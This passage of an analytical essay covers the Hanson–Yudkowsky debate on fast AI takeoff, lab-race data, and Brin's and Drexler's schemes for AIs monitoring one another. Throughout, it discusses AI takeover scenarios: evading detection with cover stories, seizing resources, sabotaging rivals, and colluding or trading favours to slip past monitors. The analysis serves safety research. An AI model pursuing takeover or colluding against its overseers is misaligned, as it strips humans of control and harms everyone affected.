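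Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently clever AI to get around such bottlenecks by ordering a few proteins by mail and using them to build its own molecular factories. Hanson pointed out that an AI that relied on outside suppliers would find it harder to build its equipment undetected. Yudkowsky thought it would invent cover stories. The disagreement over growth thus becomes one over monitoring, and each answer depends on how capable the AI already is. An AI that still needs ordinary factories has to deal with thousands of people, any of whom might ask questions.

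They also disagreed about how fast the AI's rise would have to be. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI's total capacity would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, or double every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind some years of work by programmers, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had nanotechnology, and more after that. He said a rise lasting two years would still support his argument. It might well support his argument about values, but two years would also give governments time to pass a law or seize a data centre, which a week would not. Hanson said that his main difficulty was a growth time "so much shorter than team lead times and reaction times".

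### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's best evidence that design matters was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's but much the same anatomy, and the two species share about 95% of their DNA. Yet a chimpanzee cannot learn 95% of what a person can, and four chimpanzees cannot do one person's work.

Natural selection produced the difference between chimpanzees and people without any insight, through trial and error with small changes to whatever already existed. If better brains had become much harder to find near the human level, progress should have slowed, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken, say, ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. It did not. Yudkowsky inferred that returns had not diminished up to the human level. He saw no reason for them to start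 diminishing there, since human thinking has many obvious flaws and neurons are extremely slow compared with transistors. An AI that understood its own design might therefore find changes as valuable as those that separate people from chimpanzees, and much faster.

He called the jump in ability only light evidence that general intelligence has a threshold, where one last small change makes everything else work. Several million years is long enough for a great many changes, he argued, and the jump may be their sum.

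Hanson did not think that a fourfold difference in size showed anything about diminishing returns, or that visible flaws in the human mind made a better one easy to design. A person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car. In the live debate he instead attributed human success to the culture people have accumulated since they acquired language, probably a million years ago. He said the rest of humanity would still outcompete a group of humans who were given better-designed brains and left alone in a forest. Yudkowsky thought other species had accumulated almost nothing, despite having had millions of years longer, because they lacked the right sort of brain.

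Both explanations can be true, since a good design may allow a species to accumulate knowledge, and that knowledge may then produce most of its gains. But the comparison with human brains supports Yudkowsky less than it first appears to on whether a single project could outrun the world. No early human with a slightly better brain outran all the others. Better genes spread through descent and better tools through imitation, so a whole population gained. An AI might be different because it could use an improvement immediately and keep it to itself, but the history of human brains gives no example of that.

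The comparison is less comforting for anyone in the position of the chimpanzees. They were no better off because humans advanced as a group.

### Who gets the improvements

By the end of the exchange, Hanson thought that most of the disagreement was about architecture and content. He used "architecture" for the most important and least modular features of a mind, and "content" for its many small, separable parts, such as facts, skills and habits of attention. He thought one project might conceivably discover a better architecture but could hardly produce all the content it needed, so it would have to buy, copy or share content.

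In "Wrapping Up", Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would improve it about a millionfold, which he thought nowhere near enough to take over the world. In 2011 Yudkowsky put the number of insights still needed at about ten, of which one or two might be especially important. Ten insights would each have to multiply ability a hundredfold to give the twenty orders of magnitude in Hanson's version, but only about fourfold to give the six orders of magnitude at the top of Yudkowsky's range. Much of their disagreement over whether insights could be powerful enough was therefore about how much the AI had to improve.

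Yudkowsky argued in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" that improvements would tend to stay with the project that made them. Two AIs that independently form a concept of an apple in effect think in different languages, even if they run the same code. AIs with different designs would find it even harder to exchange ideas. In 2008 nobody who wrote a new AI program bought ready-made knowledge for it, because it was easier to let the program learn from examples. Improvements to code were also hard to share. By the time AIs were sophisticated enough to understand and adopt one another's best ideas, they would already be able to do AI research, and he expected one of them to have taken off before then.

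Hanson thought that this mistook an early stage of the technology for a permanent one. In "Shared AI Wins" he recalled steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. He argued that new technologies nearly always begin with many designs and settle on a few, partly because users and suppliers need things to fit together. Companies with customers usually need compatible systems, though academic researchers can do without them. People who start from scratch rarely beat an established group that shares its improvements. He therefore had some hope for Cyc, Lenat's later attempt to enter a vast store of common-sense knowledge by hand, because other AIs might draw on it.

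Hanson's prediction holds only if leaks keep pace with growth. Suppose a rival project copies everything the leader does, but three months late. If ability doubles every year, the leader is only about 19% ahead. If it doubles every month, as the whole economy might in Hanson's forecast, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. A delay that is harmless at today's pace could therefore be enough to produce a runaway winner at the pace Hanson forecasts, unless copying also becomes much faster.

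Yudkowsky also argued that humans could fall behind even if no single AI got ahead of the others. If AIs traded their improvements freely, biological humans still could not install them, and would be like a country that can neither receive investment nor adopt new technology. He told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that AIs would keep up with one another than that humans would keep up with AIs. Hanson's world could therefore have plenty of AIs able to monitor a leading AI, but no humans able to monitor any of them.

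### War, trade and the case for a singleton

Hanson worried that talk of a runaway winner could help produce one. In "Total Tech Wars" he observed that any new technology can look like a battle for survival. If one group believes its rivals want total victory, it stops sharing and puts everything into winning, and the rivals then have reason to do the same. He wanted developers to seek ordinary profits and let themselves depend on one another.

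Yudkowsky answered that this depends on the technology. If progress is smooth, no project gets far ahead, even without sharing. If it is steep, a project that hoards its discoveries will pull ahead, but an agreement to share can prevent this. There may also be cliffs, where a project that has shared everything so far might make one more discovery and be able to take over the world. Or it might leave the agreement, keep its own work secret and go on reading everyone else's. He accepted that prophecies could be self-fulfilling where progress is steep, and thought nanotechnology was probably such a case, but he expected cliffs in AI.

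The distinction between steep but gradual progress and a sudden jump is probably the most useful one in the debate for mutual monitoring. If progress is gradual, rivals who watch one another can notice that someone has begun to hoard while they still have time to respond. If one last discovery causes a sudden jump, they may be too late even if they see that discovery and understand it perfectly.

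In Yudkowsky's illustration, an AI that is indifferent to people and far ahead of everyone else would gain 10 units by trading with them and 1,000 by taking the universe, so it would take the universe. Hanson replied that an "unfriendly" AI would of course fight rather than trade if the word meant an AI that saw itself in a total war, but that Yudkowsky had not yet defined it. The example works without a definition, though, because even Bostrom's AI that cares only about the digits of pi would want the resources.

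They also differed about what people should hope for. In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky said he found a future without a singleton abhorrent. He thought many powers, each able to attack any other, would waste enormous resources on defence and race to seize whatever nobody yet owned. Nor could anyone stop a sadist from torturing vast numbers of conscious minds on his own computers. His second choice, if AIs could not improve quickly enough to take over, was a democratic singleton in which people would copy their minds into computers and live under a common constitution, with the majority in control.

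Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose the right sort, but he dreaded the war that might be needed to create it. He thought a project that announced its AI would take over the world was declaring war on everyone else, however kind it said the AI would be. He considered the announcement especially dangerous if the project then proved unable to take over. Yudkowsky objected that he was writing a computer program and had not stabbed anyone. Hanson said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he shared its assumptions, and he thought that if most people shared them, governments would regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons.

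Hanson preferred liability and property. Just as the owner of a pit bull should be able to pay for any injuries it causes, AI developers should be insured against the harm their AIs cause. Insurers would test the AIs and slow development if the results worried them. Developers who feared that a rival might finish first could exchange shares or information with it. Hanson thought the AIs would leave humans alone because exterminating humans would threaten the institutions that kept peace among the AIs.

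Yudkowsky thought, as he had in his letter to Drexler, that AIs could easily agree to leave humans out. Hanson thought it would be hard to do this and keep the institutions intact. Colonial history gives Yudkowsky some support. Colonial governments often protected their settlers' property carefully while taking land from the people who already lived there, and this did not make the settlers' titles worthless.

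Hanson also asked whether an AI's creators could slow its growth as it neared human level and examine its goals, and whether computer copies of human minds, running faster than people, might be able to track it. Both monitoring proposals assume that the AI's goals will be visible while it is still weak, which Yudkowsky thought people should not count on.

### What has happened since

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM whose predictions were better*, a 2023 LessWrong post, compared the two men's predictions with what happened over the following fifteen years. It concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, and readers disagreed at length in the comments.

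Yudkowsky was right that Cyc would achieve little, and that AI would progress faster than efforts to copy human brains, which Hanson had thought slightly more likely to succeed first. He was also largely right to doubt that AIs would each reach human level in one narrow trade, just as nobody would expect an economy to be able to make toasters but not light bulbs. Large language models learned many kinds of work at once. Hanson's worst mistake now seems to be his 2008 dismissal as "pure fantasy" of the idea that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence.

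But developers trained these models on a large part of everything people have written, so the data were accumulated human content rather than raw in Hanson's sense. Yudkowsky could point to AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed human players of the board game Go in 2017 without studying any human games. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for rapid progress by narrow tools. DeepMind's program for the more complicated game StarCraft II, however, needed human games to get started.

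Hanson also did well on hardware. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. The LessWrong post argues that almost all later progress needed far more computing power than that. It dates this growing need for computing power to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program whose developers used graphics processors to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. Some readers objected that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from a paper explaining today's methods than from a shipment of today's chips. Even if they are right about 2008, developers since then have needed both better methods and better chips.

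The evidence on sharing mostly favours Hanson. Most leading developers adopted the same basic design, the transformer, so an improvement in one place could help with language, speech and images elsewhere. Researchers have also merged the knowledge of two networks by averaging their internal numbers. However, as one reader pointed out, this generally requires networks that shared a starting point and early training. Yudkowsky's example of two AIs with private concepts of an apple still fairly describes two models that different companies trained separately.

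AI developers turned out not to need a common language of thought to copy from one another's systems. By 2023 hobbyists were training freely available models on text written by OpenAI's GPT-4, which copied some of its behaviour without any access to its internals. This makes it difficult for a company to keep its best model's abilities to itself if it sells access to that model. The difficulty is much smaller for a company that reserves the model for its own researchers, as UberTool planned to do.

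Yudkowsky said in 2021 that deep learning had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality could be more extreme than his own position. He seems right about speed, but much of the gain came from chips and text that several companies could obtain, so deep learning's progress is poor evidence that one project would have the gains to itself.

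One of Yudkowsky's 2008 scenarios fits the facts better than the one he emphasized. In it, programmers with only partial insight build a mind that does many things well but cannot redesign itself. It improves fairly smoothly because they keep pushing it and give it huge amounts of hardware. He thought this less likely than a sudden rise and said it would count against him to some degree. He ruled out only the next stage, in which such an AI passes the cleverest humans and still improves smoothly, without ever understanding its own workings well enough to take off. Neither man's prediction about that stage has had a proper test, because people still direct AI research.

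The need for hardware has so far made monitoring easier. A large data centre has a fixed site, a builder and an electricity supplier that monitors can trace, but a program that could become superhuman on an old desktop would be almost impossible to find. Yudkowsky once wanted to build the winning AI, but he now wants nobody to build it and has come to support an international ban on very large clusters of AI chips. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, he now regards Friendly AI as a failed project because developers build systems whose inner workings they cannot see.

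Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* describes a discussion in which Yudkowsky argued for a treaty that would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence. Mark Miller, a senior fellow at the Foresight Institute, replied that such a pause would make a singleton more likely, and he considers a singleton the greatest danger. For example, a secret project could ignore the ban, and its head start would grow for as long as everyone else obeyed.

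## The race among AI laboratories, 2023 to 2026

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008, nobody had built an AI that was good at many things, so they had no leads to measure. Several laboratories now sell such systems, and outsiders run the same tests on all of them. The results show how long each leader stayed ahead before rivals caught up. They do not show whether leads will matter more once AI does most of the research, because that depends on how fast AI is improving by then.

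### How long leaders stay in front

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research institute Epoch AI, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models in turn held the top position, for a median of about seven weeks each and a maximum of 98 days.

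Companies stay ahead for longer than their models do, because a laboratory's new model often beats its own previous leader. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 then led for 98, so the company led for 194 consecutive days. It seems to have led for another seven months in 2025, from the release of o3 in April until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would be somewhat longer if it counted only clear differences.

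Some recent leads are too small to mean much. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on the index by 161 points to 160. By early July GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points, since old scores shift slightly whenever the institute adds tests and models. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 0.3 points is about a week of progress. The margin of error on each score spans more than 11 points, or over nine months of progress. Even if much of that error affects both models alike, nobody could tell from the index which company was ahead. On a different index, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second in early September. Meta was the third-ranked laboratory.

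Other developers trail by months. Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. An earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The method is lenient because it counts an open model as caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was eight points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

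Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that the best performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. Monitors who watch large data centres therefore have about a year to observe a new level of ability before it spreads to machines they cannot track.

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI points out that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. In May 2026, for example, its list included Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which was unreleased and had no score. If one laboratory keeps each model to itself for three months and its rivals release theirs immediately, its true lead is three months longer than it looks. If all laboratories wait equally long,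 the visible leads are about right, but the public underestimates how advanced the laboratories are.

### What shortens and lengthens a lead

Leads have been short partly because discoveries leak, as Hanson predicted, and because rivals can train on a model's answers once the model is on sale. Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including which promising ideas failed.

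Meta had fallen well behind by 2025, when it recruited a new team and largely started again. In April 2026 its Muse Spark scored 154.6 on the index, against 157.9 for the best model, a gap of about three months at the recent pace of progress. This recovery is encouraging for anyone who hopes rivals can keep up with a leader, although Meta had far more money and chips than most followers could get.

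A rival could catch up faster by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It would have the same model within hours, but it would still need the chips to run that model in quantity, and it would not have the staff and experiments that produce the next one. The theft could therefore reduce the leader's head start to almost nothing, but the gap could then grow again.

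A laboratory can lengthen its lead by keeping its best model for its own researchers. Rivals then cannot get the model's answers or see what is possible. The laboratory gives up revenue from that model, but it can do research with the chips that would have served customers.

Computing power is harder to copy than an idea. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an April 2026 estimate that five large cloud companies own more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and, once AI does the research, more AI researchers. A lagging laboratory can hire away an engineer in a month, but a data centre takes much longer to build. The concentration of ownership also helps monitoring because there are few owners to watch, and a coalition of them could probably supply a lagging rival with chips.

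### What seven weeks is worth

The earlier calculation for a rival three months behind can also be applied to the leads measured today. A leader seven weeks ahead is about 1.3 times as able as the follower if ability doubles every four months, and 128 times as able if it doubles every week. The table gives the leader's advantage for a seven-week lead and for the average lags of open and Chinese models.

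| Head start | Doubling every year | Every four months | Every month | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 3 times | 128 times |
| Four months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times | about 170,000 times |
| Seven months | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 128 times | about 1.5 billion times |

Nobody knows which column describes the present race, because a point on the index is not a fixed multiple of ability.

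A small difference in growth rate can take years to produce a large lead. If two systems start level and one grows 5% faster, it becomes twice as able as the other only after the slower one has doubled 20 times. At one doubling every four months, this takes nearly seven years, which leaves plenty of time to copy whatever made the faster system faster. At one doubling a week, it takes 20 weeks.

These calculations assume that the doubling time stays the same. If each improvement speeds up the next, the doubling time shrinks. A simple model is dA/dt = kA², where A is ability and k reflects how good the system is at improving itself. As in Yudkowsky's naive calculation, a system that becomes twice as able needs half as long for its next doubling. From a starting level A₀, ability after time t is A₀/(1 − kA₀t), which becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kA₀).

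If this takes one system 104 weeks, a rival that starts at the same level with a 5% higher k gets there in about 99 weeks. At that point, the slower system is only 21 times as able as it was at the start.

| Week | Slower system (start = 1) | Faster system (start = 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| 90 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 1.5 |
| 95 | 11.6 | 24.5 | 2.1 |
| 98 | 17.3 | 94.5 | 5.5 |
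| 99 | 20.8 | 2,080 | 100 |

After a year the faster system is 5% ahead, which no existing test could detect reliably. After 95 weeks it is about twice as able as its rival, and four weeks later it is a hundred times as able. A head start has much the same effect. If the systems are identical but one starts seven weeks earlier, the later one is at about 15 times its starting level when the earlier one finishes.

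A difference in chips could matter even more. If twice the computing power doubled k, the better-equipped system would finish in 52 weeks. Its rival would by then be only twice as able as at the start. In practice, doubling the number of researchers, human or artificial, rarely doubles the speed of research, because some of them duplicate one another's work.

The model must break down at some point, since no machine can be infinitely able. Eth and Davidson (2025) give two physical reasons in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organization Forethought. Signals need time to travel through a computer, so improvements cannot arrive arbitrarily fast. A fixed stock of hardware can also run only a finite number of different programs, one of which must be the best.

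If neither system can exceed 1,000 times its starting level, the gap between them can close. The faster one reaches that ceiling just before week 99, when it is about 49 times as able as the slower one. The slower one draws level again about five weeks later. It is in danger only during those weeks, and only if the faster one can use them to stop it from catching up.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

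Eth and Davidson looked for evidence on whether growth would accelerate like this if AI did all AI research and the number of chips stayed fixed. They illustrate the question with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, researchers know how to run the AI on half as many chips, so the same hardware holds two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the resulting four AIs need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fizzles out.

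If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. Each later doubling takes 50% more papers, but twice as many AIs share the work, so it takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, and infinitely many of them would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed.

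Eth and Davidson express this with r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each takes longer, and at exactly 1 growth is exponential. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still improves about thirtyfold in 300 days.

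The value of r also determines how far a follower falls behind in ability. Suppose two laboratories go through the same sequence, with the follower always a month behind, and the first doubling takes each of them 30 days. If r is 3, the leader would reach the physical limits after about 81 days, when the follower had completed little more than two doublings. If r is 0.7, the leader is twice as able as the follower after its first month but only about a quarter more able after ten months.

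Estimates of r vary widely. For image recognition, the best-studied case that resembles today's AI, the median estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates are 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for learning by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. A rough calculation for algorithms in general gives about 4. After adjusting upward for improvements that these measures miss, Eth and Davidson estimate that r is between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty.

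All of these estimates come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year. If researchers found better algorithms partly because they could run bigger experiments, r would be lower with a fixed number of chips. More efficient software lets each experiment use less computing power, but that helps less if only experiments on very large models are informative. Training could also slow progress, because a laboratory may need months to train each new model before it can help with the next. Eth and Davidson think that better methods could gradually shorten training. Their estimates make acceleration plausible, but I don't think they show that it is likely under every sort of bottleneck.

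If software did improve this quickly, rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power would soon be out of date, because a laboratory could make its AI far more capable on the chips it already had. Monitors would need to follow research inside the laboratory and test the models it used there. People might also restrict progress when it sped up and ease the restrictions when it slowed. Eth and Davidson compare this with how governments imposed and lifted restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

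Evidence from the laboratories is still limited. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A later Epoch AI analysis of four measures of ability found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. But since September 2024 the index has risen at a roughly constant rate. One jump followed by steady growth looks more like the effect of a new method than of progress that speeds up further progress.

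The signs that AI is helping with programming are clearer. Epoch AI searched the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for days on which its developers added a piece of code that would have taken a very large effort. Such days rose from about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. However, writing more code is only one part of making a better AI.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the company used its own models to rate it. Anthropic had not found a sustained twofold acceleration, but this is little evidence against the feedback argument, because it doesn't show how fast research would go if AI did nearly everything. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only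 about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed, and 95% to increase it twentyfold.

### From a lead to a victory

A leader also has to turn its advantage into power over its rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI improved gradually, because a short lead in time can be a large lead in technology when progress is fast. If progress were 30 times as fast as in the 1940s, a seven-week lead would be roughly equivalent to the 49 months between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs. The United States did not exploit its 49-month lead, though another government might have.

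A model that philosophers published in 2023 compares three lengths of time: how long the leader needs to prepare an attack, how long the follower needs to prepare a defence, and how far the follower lags behind. If both AIs develop at the same speed, an attack succeeds when

attack time < defence time + lag.

How long the AIs take to develop doesn't matter, because it delays both of them equally. If an attack takes 60 days to prepare and a defence takes 30, the follower is safe if it is less than 30 days behind, but would lose if it were seven weeks behind. If a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, the leader can win however small its head start.

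It is hard to say whether the attack or the defence takes longer to prepare. In computer security, an attacker with few resources needs to find only one weakness, but a defender with few resources will probably find a different one. A defender with enough resources to find nearly all the weaknesses is in a much better position. Followers could also start early, by using today's AI to find and repair flaws in their systems before any dangerous rival exists. If the defence is ready in advance, a follower could lag by as much time as the attack takes to prepare and still defend itself.

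The same model can include the leader's doubts about whether to attack. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 20. It should attack if it thinks its chance of success is above 50%. If the others can punish a failed attack severely enough to lower its value to −100, the leader needs a chance above 80%. Having more rivals also discourages an attack. A leader that would beat any one of nine rivals 90% of the time would beat all nine only 39% of the time, if the outcomes were independent. If all nine relied on the same flawed software, the leader's chance of beating them all could be close to 90%.

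An AI that does not know whether it is ahead has another reason not to attack, since it may need to defend itself against someone else. If mutual monitoring lets rivals see one another's progress clearly, the leader learns that it is ahead and the followers learn that they are in danger. Monitoring would then make an attack more tempting for the leader, unless the followers could use what they learned to prepare for one.

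The model leaves out bargaining and treats a completed defence as permanent. It also takes the attack time as given, although the time a quickly improving AI needs to prepare an attack would presumably shrink each week.

### The case for many lasting AIs

In January 2026 Beren Millidge gave further reasons to doubt there would be a runaway winner. He argued that one AI could escape the rest only if its ability doubled in much less time than its head start. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a laboratory seven weeks ahead cannot finish even one extra generation before its rivals catch up. New chips and power stations take longer still. Millidge also argued that returns diminish, pointing out that developers have needed rapidly growing resources to keep up a steady rate of improvement.

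Growing research effort does not show that returns are too low for a runaway, because that depends on how fast software improves relative to effort. If effort doubles every 18 months and software doubles every six, then r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of effort, is 3, and progress would accelerate if the software did the research.

The point about training is stronger, at least for now. But Millidge concedes that developers can improve the programs around a model without retraining it, and that future AIs may learn as they work, as people do. A laboratory whose AI could learn this way would not have to wait months for the next generation.

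Millidge also doubted that a leader could gain control quickly enough. Elections come years apart, and earning enough money to buy most of the world's chips would probably take longer than a few months. Sabotaging rival laboratories by hacking them would be faster. He suspected that a superintelligence would be very good at this, though the other laboratories would have AIs nearly as capable to defend them.

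If no AI wins quickly, Millidge expects the weaker ones to ally against the strongest. He compares this with strategy games such as Civilization, in which a larger empire grows faster because it has more land, science and soldiers. A player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually wins. But human opponents understand what is happening and ally against the leader, and the game can settle into a long stalemate between two blocs.

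He therefore concludes that if a single dominant AI would probably have bad goals, a laboratory that cannot win the race may still do some good by staying close behind, because this leaves the leading AI less time to take over. But a close competitor also gives the leading laboratory a reason to hurry and spend less on safety, which could make its AI's goals worse.

The comparison with games assumes that the players can see who is ahead. Rivals of a leading laboratory see mainly the models it chooses to release. They also have to act while their combined strength still exceeds the leader's. In the example of two systems whose k differs by 5%, two of the slower systems together would be stronger than the leader in week 90, if strengths add up. It would take six to exceed the leader in week 98 and about a hundred in week 99. A coalition that inspected the leader every three months might see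 nothing unusual at one visit and be too weak to stop it by the next.

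## Brin's and Drexler's proposals for AIs that check one another

Two older proposals would have AIs watch one another constantly instead of relying on occasional inspections. David Brin, a science fiction writer whose book *AIlien Minds* came out in March 2026, wants many independent AIs to compete under common rules and expose one another's misconduct. Eric Drexler, to whom Yudkowsky wrote his letter about messengers and thermostats, wants to divide large tasks among AIs that have little opportunity or reason to conspire. Both want arrangements that would work even with selfish AIs, unlike Waser's four voting AIs, which were Friendly from the start.

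### Brin's reciprocal accountability

People have always had to live with others who were cleverer or more powerful than themselves, such as kings, priests and lawyers. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, Brin (2026) argues that only open, regulated competition among such people has ever kept them from doing great harm, because it gives each a reason to look for the others' mistakes. Companies advertise their rivals' faults, for example, and a lawyer's most attentive critic is the opposing lawyer. Brin calls this reciprocal accountability and finds it in markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. He wants enough different kinds of AI to hold one another to account in the same way, with humans taking part as far as they can.

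Mutual monitoring requires AIs that others can tell apart. A court cannot punish a program that has no fixed identity, and customers cannot avoid it. Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Brin, reports that he wants a unique digital licence for every AI agent and "white hat" AIs to fight malicious ones on people's behalf. He would also reward AIs that expose wrongdoing, so that an AI gains more by informing on a rival than by joining it. A licensing scheme would have to define what counts as one AI. If a company runs the same model in a million conversations at once under a single licence, nobody can tell from the licence which copy misbehaved. If each copy has its own licence, that licence expires when the conversation ends.

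Brin does not expect AI developers to agree to stop. In Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, he says biologists were able to agree on a pause in genetic engineering in 1975 because the important researchers were few, all knew of one another, and worked openly. He thinks none of this holds for AI.

It is less clear why powerful AIs would accept the arrangement. Brin argues that open competition has produced far more wealth and discovery than any hierarchy, and that clever AIs will notice this. He adds that they may see no sign of other civilizations in the sky and conclude that most fell under a single ruler and stagnated. But an empty sky has many other possible explanations, and an AI that wanted only paperclips might be content with stagnation. Brin concedes that accountability is inconvenient for anyone already at the top. He also suspects that an AI could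 easily split itself into independent units but would struggle to keep them separate enough to compete sincerely.

Brin also thinks every competitive system soon collapses unless somebody makes and enforces rules, and that rich cheats constantly threaten markets and democracies. He proposes a very light "overmind", like the planetary consciousness in his novel *Earth*, that supervises the competitors but otherwise leaves them alone. If the overmind could enforce its rules on every AI, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. Reciprocal accountability would then depend partly on the good conduct of an agency with no rivals.

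In *Gaming the Future*, Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute try to do without such an agency. They propose a world in which many AIs with different owners deal with one another only by consent. Property rights, contracts and cryptographic payment systems would make cooperation so useful that newcomers would rather join the system than replace it. Nobody would hire an AI again after it broke a contract. They model this system on the checks and balances of the United States Constitution.

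The threat of not being hired works only on an AI that needs the work, and a very capable one might no longer need human customers. It is also hard to say which dealings are voluntary. The heat from enough computers would warm the planet for people who had never agreed to it, so the AIs might keep every contract they had made and still leave the Earth too hot to live on.

### Drexler's conditions against collusion

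Drexler had the outline of his plan by about 1990, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it. It appeared as section 20 of *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). Unlike Brin, he doubts that great intelligence has to belong to a being with plans of its own. "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity," he writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a 2025 restatement, Drexler divides the work of a large project into four roles. If a city wanted a flood barrier, several AIs would compete to propose designs and criticize one another's. People would choose a design, with advice from other AIs that competed to find problems. Specialized AIs would then carry out the plan in small steps, while a fourth group checked the budget and schedule and reported to people. The organization could be far more capable than any human one without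 any single AI running the project.

Critics usually object that the AIs would collude. Drexler answers by listing conditions that make collusion easier and the opposite conditions, which make it harder.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| There are few AIs | There are many |
| A plot can succeed although some refuse to join | A single refusal ruins it |
| The AIs have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict |
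| Any AI can communicate with any other | Information passes through a few narrow channels |
| They deal with one another repeatedly and see what the others do | Each makes one decision and sees little |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Drexler points out that much of the right-hand column is already good engineering practice. Developers get better answers by asking several different models and having others look for errors. They can use a fixed model that remembers nothing from one question to the next, and tell it only what the task requires. They can also keep the AIs from sharing a clock, which makes it hard for them to act at the same moment. An auditor can restart a model from a saved state and vary the question to see whether its answer changes suspiciously.

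The AI that designs the flood barrier might offer a critic a favour for overlooking a flaw. But if both AIs forget the exchange afterwards, neither can count on the other to return a favour. With ten critics, the designer would have to persuade all ten without knowing what they want or whether its message will reach them.

Drexler claims only that some arrangements of this kind resist collusion, so a critic cannot refute him by describing one that doesn't. The logic is sound, but a developer still needs to know which arrangements work. Drexler accepts that copies of one model are a special problem and says designers should often treat them as a single source of information.

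Drexler's plan conflicts with Brin's on one point, whether AIs should have lasting identities. Brin wants them to, so that each AI can earn a reputation and be held accountable for its past actions. Drexler wants AIs to interact briefly and remember nothing, because a reputation for keeping promises helps AIs conspire as much as it helps them trade honestly. An organization that runs all the AIs could reconcile the two plans by keeping records that only its overseers can read and giving the AIs new names for every task. But independent AIs on an open market would probably find ways to recognize one another.

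Limits on memory and communication might also make a system slower. A laboratory that adopted Drexler's safeguards on its own could therefore fall behind one that did not. If all the leading laboratories adopted them, none would fall behind the others, but somebody would have to verify that they had.

### How many informers are enough

Both proposals depend on at least one AI refusing to collude with the others. Suppose a group of AIs is planning something harmful and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If ten AIs decide independently, the chance that all stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one reports the plan is about 65%. With fifty AIs, it rises to about 99.5%. But if the AIs are copies that always make the same decision, the chance of a report stays at 10% however many there are.

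Real AIs are likely to fall between these extremes. If they come from five model families, and all the models in a family always make the same decision, there are only five independent decisions.

| Number of AIs | All independent | Five families | All copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 41% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 41% | 10% |

A sixth family would add more than another forty copies of the existing five.

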